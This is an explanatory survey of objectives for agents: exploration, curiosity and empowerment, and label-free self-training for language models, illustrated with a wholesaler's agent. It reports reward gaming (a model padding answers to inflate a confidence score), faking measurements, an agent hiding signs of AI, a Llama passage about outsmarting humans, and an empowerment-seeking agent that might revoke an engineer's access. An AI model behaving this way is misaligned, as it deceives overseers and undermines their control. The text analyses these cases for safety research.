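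If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that a related plan of Musk's, to make AI "truth-seeking", has already gone wrong. xAI instructed its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that adjusting the instructions hadn't worked and complained that the problems lay in the underlying model. The episode supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably install the goal they want. It is weak evidence about agents that seek information gain, because a written instruction to a language model is not a learning objective.

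### Exploring until something breaks

Exploration can be dangerous even when an agent explores only to gain reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any world a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position.

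The proof also relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true world leads towards nearly the highest possible reward forever. Under both conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance.

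If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer do anything that might destroy it.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep returning to every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. Suppose it tries one $n$ times and then gives it up for good. Another possible world looks identical so far but grants the highest reward forever once the agent makes attempt $n+1$. An agent that never makes that attempt would fall short of the best possible reward in that world, which breaks the guarantee.

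Some of those courses of action are dangerous. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best reward only on average over time.

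The theorem does not cover agents that seek only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. But it can avoid only the traps it can foresee, and it has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves it free to learn, such as the wholesaler going bankrupt while the servers keep running.

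The theorem applies only to agents whose designers insist on a guarantee of near-perfect performance in every possible world, so it doesn't cover every agent that explores for reward. An agent without that guarantee may decide that a further experiment isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

### What information is worth to a perfect planner

A perfect planner needs no bonus for learning, because it already accounts for how much an experiment would improve its later choices. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and lever C gives 0.6 on every pull. As before, A's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely at the start.

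The first pull of A is worth 0.5 on average, which is 0.1 less than C would pay. If it lands heads, the expected value of another pull of A rises to 0.82. If it lands tails, that value falls to 0.18 and the agent can return to C for 0.6. The expected value of the next pull is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.71.$$

Trying A first lowers the expected reward from the current pull by 0.1 but raises it by 0.11 on the next, so it is worthwhile even with only two pulls left. The expected total is 1.21 from trying A first and 1.20 from pulling C twice. With three pulls left, trying A is worth 0.129 more than staying with C. Over a very large number of pulls, the planner's average reward approaches 0.75 per pull, because it can collect 0.9 per pull if A favours heads and 0.6 otherwise.

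This planner seeks only information that might change what it does. If C's reward were 1, it would never pull A. It would also ignore the archive of old tracking numbers unless one of them could help with an order.

However, the agent's judgement depends on its starting beliefs. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a one-half probability of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the outset and switching to the first if it gives nothing has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then no longer worth the lost reward,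 so the agent will never find out if the button starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

The beliefs can also be much worse than these. Aslanides cites a theorem by Leike and Hutter that an agent's starting beliefs can commit it to one policy for as long as that policy is worth more than some small amount. For example, an agent that believed any departure from its routine would bring ruin would never gather the evidence to correct that belief. The wholesaler's agent needs starting beliefs that treat changes in the company as plausible, or it may not notice that a courier it rejected in January has become the best one by June.

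### How large a bonus should be

Most agents can't plan over every possible future. An agent that looks only one step ahead would always pull C, because it sees the cost of trying A but not the later benefit. The designer can compensate by adding expected information gain to the reward with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid a] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG} \mid a].$$

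On the first pull, A scores $0.5 + 0.531\lambda$ and C scores 0.6, so the agent tries A if $\lambda$ is above $0.1/0.531$, or about 0.19. After one tail, A scores $0.18 + 0.211\lambda$, and the agent pulls it again if $\lambda$ is above $0.42/0.211$, or about 2.

| Weight on information | First pull | After one tail | After two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | C | – | – |
| 0.19 to 2 | A | C | – |
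| 2 to 16 | A | A | C |
| Above 16 | A | A | A |

An agent with a weight above 2 gives up 0.42 of expected reward on its second pull to learn more. This can be worthwhile if the agent has enough time to use what it learns. A perfect planner would also pull A again after a tail, but only with at least 21 pulls left. A weight between 0.19 and 2 therefore leads to the same choices as a perfect planner with 2 to 20 pulls left, and no fixed weight is right for every number of pulls.

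The right weight also depends on the units of reward. Suppose the designer chooses a weight of 0.3, which is enough for the agent to try A. If both payoffs then double, the agent gives up 0.2 in reward on a first trial and needs a weight of 0.38 to try A. The wholesaler's agent could likewise stop exploring just because the average order grew after the company bought its competitor.

### Ways to combine reward and information

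A designer who keeps reward can add information gain in several ways, which behave differently when the world changes. Suppose lever A's setting now flips with probability 0.05 between pulls, and a one-step agent has just learned for certain that A favours tails. A will probably favour heads again before long, for stretches that average 20 pulls, and each pull of A during those stretches would yield 0.3 more reward than C on average.

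With a fixed weight of 1, the agent pulls C four times and then returns to A, because its uncertainty has grown enough to justify trying A again. The weighted sum therefore keeps working without anyone restarting it, as long as the agent's beliefs allow for change and the reward's scale stays roughly the same.

A bonus that fades with time suits a fixed world, where it encourages early exploration and later leaves the agent to pursue reward alone. It fails here because A can score at most $0.5 + 0.531\lambda$, even when the agent knows nothing about A's current setting. Once the weight $\lambda$ falls below 0.19, an agent that has moved to C never goes back. Fading might still work if the bonus depended on the agent's uncertainty rather than its age, but information gain already depends on uncertainty and needs no fading weight.

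The designer can also separate the search for information from the search for reward. BayesExp starts exploring when its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, then continues for many steps before checking again, so it can complete investigations that yield information only at the end. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which replaces the threshold with a probability of exploring that rises with how much it expects to learn.

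A threshold in bits doesn't depend on the units of reward, which is an advantage when nobody can retune the agent. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, the agent would return to the flipping lever, A, on its fourth pull whether the reward from C was 0.6 or 600. But the agent would also explore when doing so meant giving up unusually large rewards. And a threshold that falls towards zero, as in BayesExp, could make the agent pull A forever if the score counted information about the lever's current setting, because each pull yields at least 0.115 bits of this kind and the threshold would eventually fall below that.

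None of these methods prevents a disastrous experiment. To prevent one, the designer can add a safety constraint on how the agent seeks reward and information. The constraint might allow only actions that the agent can probably undo, which is one of several approaches that Cohen and colleagues list. The wholesaler's agent could then test a repair on a copy of the database but not on the only original. The constraint has to limit the total risk over the agent's whole period of operation, because a 0.1% chance of permanent loss each day adds up to a 31% chance over a year.

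Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor act, the more often it hands over control. When it keeps control, it pursues reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that, with a bounded planning horizon, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and its chance of handing over control goes to zero.

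Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten maze where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random while avoiding them. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, one other agent and the mentor, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The agents that explored for themselves kept exploring until they fell into traps.

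A human mentor would count as supervision, but Cohen and colleagues note that the mentor could be an existing agent that people trust to be safe, even if it does the job poorly. The wholesaler might use a frozen copy of its January agent. That copy would reflect which actions were safe in January, and it might not account for a backup system that stopped working in May. The proof also doesn't guarantee safety when Mentee acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong in a new situation.

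Active inference, the account of action that goes with the free energy principle, joins the two aims in a single quantity. Millidge presents it as a unified framework in which information-seeking exploration arises alongside the pursuit of preferred outcomes. In a common form, the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tilde p(o) \mid a\right] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG} \mid a].$$

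Here $\tilde p(o)$ is a probability that is higher the more the designer wants outcome $o$. Both terms are in bits, so the formula seems to need no weight.

The designer still sets the weight, but through the preferences. Suppose the designer makes $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $2^{\beta r}$ for an outcome with payoff $r$. Minimising expected free energy is then equivalent to maximising the weighted sum with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. In the original example, where A's setting never changes, the agent tries A if the designer makes a payoff of 1 less than about 40 times as probable as a payoff of 0. If the ratio is below about 1.4, the agent keeps pulling A even after a tail.

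Preferences in this form can also fail badly when something new arrives. Suppose that in January the designer, who had never seen the competitor's part numbers, assigned a probability of 0.0001 to orders containing them. The agent would then receive a penalty of 13.3 bits for each such order, which would give it a strong reason to turn those customers away.

Millidge also distinguishes between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. An agent with an evidence objective favours outcomes with a high preferred probability, while one with a divergence objective tries to make the actual frequencies of outcomes match the preferred ones. If the designer specifies that deliveries should be on time with probability 0.95, the first agent will try to make every delivery on time and the second will try to make one in twenty late.

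For the wholesaler's agent, a fixed threshold in bits and a strict limit on irreversible actions seem more robust than a weight that somebody has to keep adjusting. The agent should still use reward to choose among the remaining actions, because none of the intrinsic objectives gives it a reason to satisfy customers rather than seek out interesting ones.

| Objective | Condition for using it | What a capable agent may do otherwise |
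|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward alone | The agent can't tamper with the measurements, and it plans well ahead | Fake the measurements, or never test a better option |
| Frozen model of human judgement | New replies stay close to those that raters saw | Write replies that score well and help nobody |
| Passive prediction | A person, rule or planner chooses the actions | Stay ignorant of actions it never takes |
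| Surprise minimisation | Disorder nearly always means failure | Drive away unusual customers |
| Surprise seeking | The world contains little noise | Provoke unpredictable replies |
| Information gain alone | Most things worth learning help with the task, and experiments do no lasting harm | Study useless facts or experiment on customers |
| Learning progress | Errors fall as the agent learns | Neglect a changing fact that it already tracks well |
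| Change in the weights | The learner adjusts its own step sizes | Watch noise |
| The agent's own empowerment | Nobody else needs control of the same things | Revoke the engineer's access |
| People's empowerment | The agent knows who the people are and what they might want | Give some people more power at the expense of those it overlooks |
| Interactivity | The designer wants to test whether an algorithm can keep learning | Create complicated patterns for itself to learn |
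| Reward with information gain | The balance between them survives changes in the scale of reward, and a constraint rules out irreversible experiments | Stop exploring too early, or explore until something breaks |

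## Objectives for language-model agents that learn after release

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that a language model won't gain people's ability to keep learning by imitating their writing. An agent built on such a model already starts with a great deal of knowledge, and if a good enough imitation of people included their ability to learn, its designer might not have to choose an objective for later learning.

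### Why imitation does not supply the learning

Byrnes considers a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights as it plays. Suppose engineers train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves over its first million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy any level of play it has seen, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played better than anything in its training data.

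An ideal imitator with unlimited computation would consider every possible program, find that a learning algorithm best explained the moves it observed, and run that algorithm. Training a transformer can only find the weights that imitate those moves most closely. Once those weights are frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce in its activations the effect of millions of weight updates in another network, each building on earlier ones. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn is to run it. Running it means using a real update rule, so the agent no longer depends on imitation.

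The main objection in the comments was that a language model can write notes. Each word it produces becomes input for the next, so a long chain of reasoning can have far more sequential steps than the network has layers. The model might work out a new concept, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on that explanation later. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about a model that has never seen linear algebra and gets a textbook in its context. He argued that understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and that the model must work through the whole chain of concepts again for every word it produces, within a fixed number of layers. The same limit would apply to notes the model wrote itself. The disagreement is about whether any text could explain a deep new subject to a network whose weights don't change. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

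Other commenters blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A network with a very large internal memory could in principle run a learning algorithm within it. One commenter reported training a small network of this kind to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and said the network still worked at step 100. But that method only has to keep a few counts and averages. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would find anything comparable for a large learner, or that the result would run with a practical amount of compute.

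A third group of replies cited papers in which transformers trained on records of other agents' learning seem to learn how to learn. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have copied an agent's later successes from the records. He suggests cutting off the records while the agent is still improving, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond that point. One commenter thought a published graph already showed such improvement, but later agreed that it didn't.

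Byrnes says his argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. It also allows for a continual learner built around a language model, since a system that keeps retraining the model's weights would count as one. He separately doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts this way. The argument matters less for small lessons that fit in a note, such as a table's new name, than for an understanding of the wholesaler's business that the agent must build up over years.

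If an agent's weights have to change after release, the update rule needs an objective. Even an agent that only takes notes needs a standard for choosing which notes to keep.

### Agreement among the model's own answers

One candidate is agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer the same question 64 times and treated the most common answer $y^*$ as the label. The reward for answer $y_i$ is

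$$R(y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i = y^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average and makes the rewarded answers more likely. The vote that determines the labels is repeated as the model changes, so a better model can produce better labels.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, this training raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-weight language model specialised for mathematics from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, though it fell slightly on a set of graduate-level science questions. The training used the test questions themselves, without their answers, but training on one set also improved results on others. In a run with a smaller model, average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy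 of the original model's majority vote.

Voting helps when the right answer is already the most popular. Take a question with two possible answers, and three independent attempts that are each right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If $p$ is 0.4, it is right only 35.2% of the time, so training on the vote reinforces the error. If each round of training makes the model answer exactly as its vote would have, a model that starts at 0.6 is right 90% of the time after four rounds, and one that starts at 0.4 is right 10% of the time.

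If the wholesaler's questions are split evenly between the two kinds, average accuracy stays at 50% throughout. But the chance that two attempts at the same question agree rises from 52% to 82%, so an agent that measured itself by agreement would record steady progress.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the errors are scattered across different answers. When errors are scattered, many wrong answers also correctly receive zero reward even if the label is wrong, because they don't match it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Early in the AIME training, 92% of the rewards were right even though only 37% of the labels were.

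The second figure can be high even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 64 answers share one error, 4 are right and 50 are scattered errors. The vote picks the shared error, so every positive reward goes to that wrong answer and the four right answers get nothing. Yet 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, are correct, because the scattered errors also get nothing. Those correct rewards limit the damage, but they don't show the model the right answer. Consistent with this, Zuo and colleagues found smaller gains on harder questions. A small model improved by 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and by 17 on the hardest.

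### When the answers share an error

The vote calculation assumed independent attempts, but all the attempts come from one model and tend to share its misconceptions. In the extreme case, a model gets the same 60% of questions right on every attempt and the rest wrong, so its vote is right 60% of the time however many attempts it makes.

| How the errors arise, at 60% accuracy | Vote of 3 | Vote of 101 |
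|---|---|---|
| Independently on every question | 64.8% | 98% |
| Independently on half the questions, identically on the rest | 62.4% | 79% |
| Identically on every question | 60% | 60% |

At 40% accuracy, shared errors also keep the vote from being less accurate than a single answer. But they look like certainty. When the wholesaler shortens its returns period in July, all 64 answers may still give the old one. If they do, they all earn a reward of 1, and the agent learns nothing because GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers.

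*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error when an agent learns from the majority vote among its own answers. The answer that would win an unlimited vote may be wrong, or a small sample may pick a different winner. Sampling more answers fixes only the second error and can make the first worse. If each attempt is right 45% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote of three is right 43% of the time and a vote of 101 only 16%. In general, an agent can't detect the first error without outside supervision, so Wang and colleagues address the second by making more cautious updates where the vote is unreliable. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

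Two other remedies also depend on the information in the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of answers to one winner and discards the rest of the distribution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using negative labels to narrow the search. Neither approach would catch the unanimous mistake about returns. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer that gains votes with every round, and uses external tools to correct it. This could correct the mistake about returns if the agent looked up the policy, because the lookup would provide information that the model doesn't have.

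### Confidence and low entropy

An agent can also reward itself for being sure. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested a method called Intuitor, which scores an answer $y$ to question $x$ by its average self-certainty:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part already written, and $U$ gives every possible next token the same probability. With only two possible tokens, the score would be zero if their probabilities were equal and 0.74 bits if they were 90% and 10%, regardless of which token was correct.

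Zhao and colleagues generated seven answers to each problem and used GRPO to favour the more confident ones. They trained a three-billion-parameter model this way on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with one model trained on correct answers and another trained on votes.

| Training signal | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval) |
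|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Votes | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics, and better on code, which the training didn't include. A smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of that gain probably came from learning to use arithmetic skills it already had.

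A model rewarded for confidence can learn to raise its score without improving its answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the answers, the learner began adding a second, already solved problem to each answer after about 100 updates. The easy text raised the average confidence score, but the answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the learner prevented this in their test, but it leaves the designer without a fixed standard, and that loss may matter more over a year than over one training run.

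Entropy minimisation rewards certainty more directly. In one version, the reward is the negative of the average entropy of the agent's next-token predictions. This is surprise minimisation applied to the agent's own words, so it too favours sending every customer the same reply. Entropy minimisation led to collapse in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

### What happens when self-training continues

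Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *No Free Lunch*) trained three models on the same 7,500 problems with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. They prove that, under certain conditions, all three rewards lower the entropy of the model's output. Accuracy generally rose for fewer than 20 updates and then declined, in some cases below its starting level. Twenty updates of 128 problems each cover about a third of the data. One exception was a model already specialised in mathematics, which kept improving.

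Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, for example by giving the answer in the required form. As training went on, the models used fewer words like "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. Zhang and colleagues think this change explains the later decline. A model that uses these words less is more certain at each step and has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

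They also found little benefit for models already trained to follow instructions. To test whether low initial entropy was the reason, they blended the weights of ordinary and instruction-trained models in different proportions and trained the mixtures. The results supported this explanation. The wholesaler's agent would presumably start from an instruction-trained model, so it might also benefit little. But voting improved several instruction-trained models in tests by Zuo and colleagues, so the finding doesn't extend to every label-free reward.

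*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of these methods, including voting, and found the same rise and fall in all of them. The paper's theory is that each method sharpens the model's initial preferences, which helps if the model tends to be confident when it is right. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the engineering, so the paper suggests using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

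A network that collapses in this way, unlike one that has lost plasticity, keeps learning its objective well while it gets worse at the task.

Training on a small set of problems was much safer. He and colleagues found that it avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a partial explanation: sharpening the answer to one problem also changes the answers to others, and past a sharp threshold these effects reinforce one another. Correcting an imbalance in the answers only moved the instability elsewhere. Models that were initially confident never collapsed, even in much longer training, but a stable model can still be confidently wrong. A forecast based on the model's state before training could rank runs by risk, but it predicted the outcome no better than always predicting collapse.

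The wholesaler's agent doesn't have a small, fixed set of problems. Training a temporary copy on each day's questions and deleting it at night would be safer, but the agent would then start every morning from its January version.

### Tasks the model sets itself

An agent can avoid voting if it practises on tasks that a computer can check. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has one model both set and solve programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a code interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, the model then gets two of these three parts and has to supply the third. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and the output 11, it has to find the input, 4.

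If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $\bar s$, the model's reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases}1-\bar s & \text{if } 0 < \bar s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, and nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. The solver separately earns 1 for each correct answer. A seven-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 percentage points on average across code and mathematics tests, without any puzzles written by people. A Llama model trained the same way also produced a worrying passage about outsmarting other machines and less intelligent humans.

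The interpreter checks whether an answer is right, but not whether the puzzle was worth solving. A model could keep earning reward by inventing longer and longer arithmetic problems that no company needs, without getting better at helping customers. An information-seeking agent might similarly read old tracking numbers.

He and colleagues describe related systems that have no interpreter. R-Zero rewards one model for writing questions that another model, the solver, answers with about 50% confidence, and it trains the solver on majority-vote answers. When a question has two possible answers, this reward favours questions on which a vote is least informative. Without other limits on what it may ask, the question writer might also score well with ambiguous questions or questions about the outcomes of coin tosses. R-Zero penalises repetition, but asking about a new coin toss each time would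 not count as repetition.

Checking helps most when it is easier than solving. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. A study by He and colleagues tested rewards from self-verification, which relies on this difference, and found continued improvement without the collapse seen with their other methods. They call the evidence preliminary. In the disagreement over closed groups of language models, a commenter cited a recent success in mathematics as evidence against Byrnes's view. Byrnes replied that the system had used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to decide what was true.

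### Predicting results and writing its own lessons

Most of the wholesaler's work has no such checker, but every action still has a result that the agent can predict. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses these results as labels. The agent starts from situations in expert demonstrations, tries actions that the expert didn't take, and records what happens. It then trains to predict the next state $s'$ from the present state $s$ and the action $a$, by reducing

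$$-\log \pi_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

The language model itself acts as the world model. It also trains to imitate the expert, so that it learns from its mistakes without repeating them. In a second version, the model writes an explanation of why the expert's action led to a better result than its own, and trains on that. Both versions improved on imitation alone in a range of environments. However, the method relies on demonstrations to supply the goals, and it needs places where wrong actions are harmless. The wholesaler's agent could run mistaken queries on a copy of the database to learn about error messages, but it shouldn't refuse refunds at random to learn about refunds.

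Some methods reward reasoning for improving predictions. In RLP, as He and colleagues describe it, a model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and the reward depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit. The text determines the correct token, so the model can't change the answer by becoming more confident. An agent that writes some of the text it later learns from would lose that protection.

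An agent may also write its own training data. In SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and updates its weights on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning favours the kinds of statements that led to better answers. Accuracy rose from 33.5% without generated statements in training to 47.0% with the full method. However, as the model trained on more passages, it became worse at answering questions about earlier ones. The method also still needs supervision, because the questions used to score the model came with known answers. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) skips the writing step by training a second network to turn a document directly into a small change in the model's weights.

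Self-distillation moves information from the context into the weights. Let $c$ be the ordinary context and $f$ some extra information, such as the result of an earlier attempt. The model with the extra information acts as a teacher for the model without it:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid c, f)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\right),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the weights that stays fixed during the update. Suppose the agent says "30 days" with probability 0.9 when a customer asks about returns, but says "14 days" with probability 0.95 if it can see July's notice. Training moves the first answer towards the second, until the agent no longer needs the notice.

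The model can learn something false if the extra information is wrong or the model misinterprets it. For example, if a customer wrongly insists that the period is 60 days and the model treats the claim as true, the same update stores the error. This may partly explain why self-distillation has had mixed results so far.

### Users' replies as a reward

Users often have information that the model lacks, and they reply without anyone asking them to label data. A reply can also contain a correction, which is more useful than a score like the one Cursor derives from its users' reactions. Wang et al. (2026), a different group from the one that studied majority votes, use users' replies as the extra information for self-distillation. If a customer writes "I asked about the blue one", the model can infer what it should have said and train towards that.

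*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. The paper cites this as arguably a case of learning under poor incentives. The agent was giving the student what the student wanted, so it hadn't disobeyed anyone. A teacher might have objected, but no teacher replied to the agent, so none influenced the update. Because the student was simulated, the experiment can't show how often real users would teach an agent such behavior.

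*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning after release to another phase of training, with the objective of doing well at the assigned job. People who sell for a living often become better at manipulation, and people paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours. An agent might change in similar ways, and its safety training could weaken. One suggested remedy is to give the agent a little training in good character before each day's new version is released. Developers would then be adding a second objective, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the first.

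The wholesaler's customers are mostly honest, but their replies could still mislead the agent. Suppose thanks earn 1 point and complaints earn 0. Customers thank the agent 95% of the time when it grants a refund they aren't entitled to, and 20% of the time when it correctly refuses. Granting the refund earns 0.75 points more on average, so the agent learns to grant every such refund, which would raise both customer satisfaction and the cost of refunds.

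A different error arises when the agent ignores customers who don't reply. Suppose that out of 100 customers who get a quick, careless answer, 27 say thank you, 3 complain and 70 say nothing, half of whom never order again. Out of 100 who get a careful answer, 48 say thank you, 12 ask for more help in an irritated tone, and 40 say nothing but stay. If the agent counts only replies, the careless answer scores 90% and the careful one 80%. The agent could correct this by waiting to see who orders again, but it would then be learning from orders, with all the difficulties of an extrinsic reward.

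### Where human judgement remains

Each of these methods removes the person who would have marked the agent's answers, but people's judgement still enters in other places.

| Learning signal | Judgement in the starting model | Judgement in the checker | Judgement in the choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Very large: the right answer must already be popular | Small: a rule for deciding when two answers match | Large: people chose questions with short, definite answers |
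| Confidence or low entropy | Very large: confidence must already go with being right | Almost none | Large: people wrote the problems |
| Self-set programming tasks | Moderate: the model must be able to write usable puzzles | Small: people wrote the interpreter, which is reliable | Moderate: people chose programming and the types of puzzle |
| Predicted results of actions | Moderate | Almost none: the environment supplies the result | Large: experts demonstrated the goals |
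| Self-written lessons | Moderate | Large where the test questions have known answers | Large: someone chose the passages |
| Self-distillation | Large: the model must interpret the extra information correctly | Depends on who or what supplied that information | Depends on which experiences the system stores |
| Users' replies | Moderate: the model must interpret the replies | Very large: users judge the results | Large: users set the tasks |

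The judgement in the starting model is the easiest to overlook, because using it adds no expense and nobody has to be present. Like a frozen model of human judgement, it goes out of date. Objectives based on agreement or confidence depend on it most, so they suit questions whose answers don't change, such as mathematics questions, better than questions about this year's returns policy.

The wholesaler's agent is best suited to learning script repairs without human supervision, because it can run each repair on a copy of the database and compare the totals. It can learn the new table names by prediction. It has no comparable way to check whether it treated a customer fairly, and training on its own confidence would only make it more confident in what it already does.

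## Checking the objective before and after release

After choosing an objective for the wholesaler's agent, the designer still has to find out what the agent does when it pursues it. Before release, the designer can score the candidates on old records, then run the agent in a copy of the company's systems where its mistakes do no damage. The agent keeps changing after release, so the testing has to continue.

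### Scoring objectives on recorded behaviour

Training a new agent for every candidate objective is slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) instead recorded seven varied agents once and calculated the objectives from the recordings. One agent acted at random, one did nothing, and one learned from the game's score. The other four used two curiosity methods, prediction error and random network distillation, each with and without the score. All seven played three Atari games for 100 million frames each, and five also played *Minecraft* for 12 million, giving 26 pairings of agent and game.

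Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to an eight-by-eight grid with four levels of brightness and counted how often each action led from one image to another. From these counts they calculated the variety of images the agent saw (input entropy), how much it learned about which image follows a given image and action (information gain), and its empowerment. Their version of empowerment measures the control the agent actually exercised, rather than the most it could have exercised. They also measured human similarity, the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

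| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Game reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1 |

Input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, while empowerment was less closely related to either. Matusch and colleagues therefore suggest combining empowerment with one of the other two. They also recommend intrinsic objectives over game reward for designers who want agents that behave like human players.

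That recommendation depends heavily on the similarity measure. Even the most human-like agent in the Atari game *Breakout* shared only 3.5% of its images with people, and in *Minecraft* the highest share was 0.004%, partly because the human recordings were much shorter. The measure also compares only the images that agents and people saw, not their actions.

Including the agent that did nothing also makes the objectives look better. It scores close to zero on almost everything, so any measure that separates it from the rest will show a positive correlation. Across the five *Minecraft* agents, the published values give a correlation of about 0.78 between information gain and human similarity. Among the four agents that did something, the correlation is negative. Four agents are too few to establish a negative relation, but the positive one depends on comparing active agents with one that did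 nothing, which no designer needs to do.

Correlations can also hide bad choices within one game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the highest information gain used random network distillation without the score. The same method with the score gained little more than half as much information but earned about 20 times as much reward. A designer who wanted reward but selected by information gain would have picked the wrong agent.

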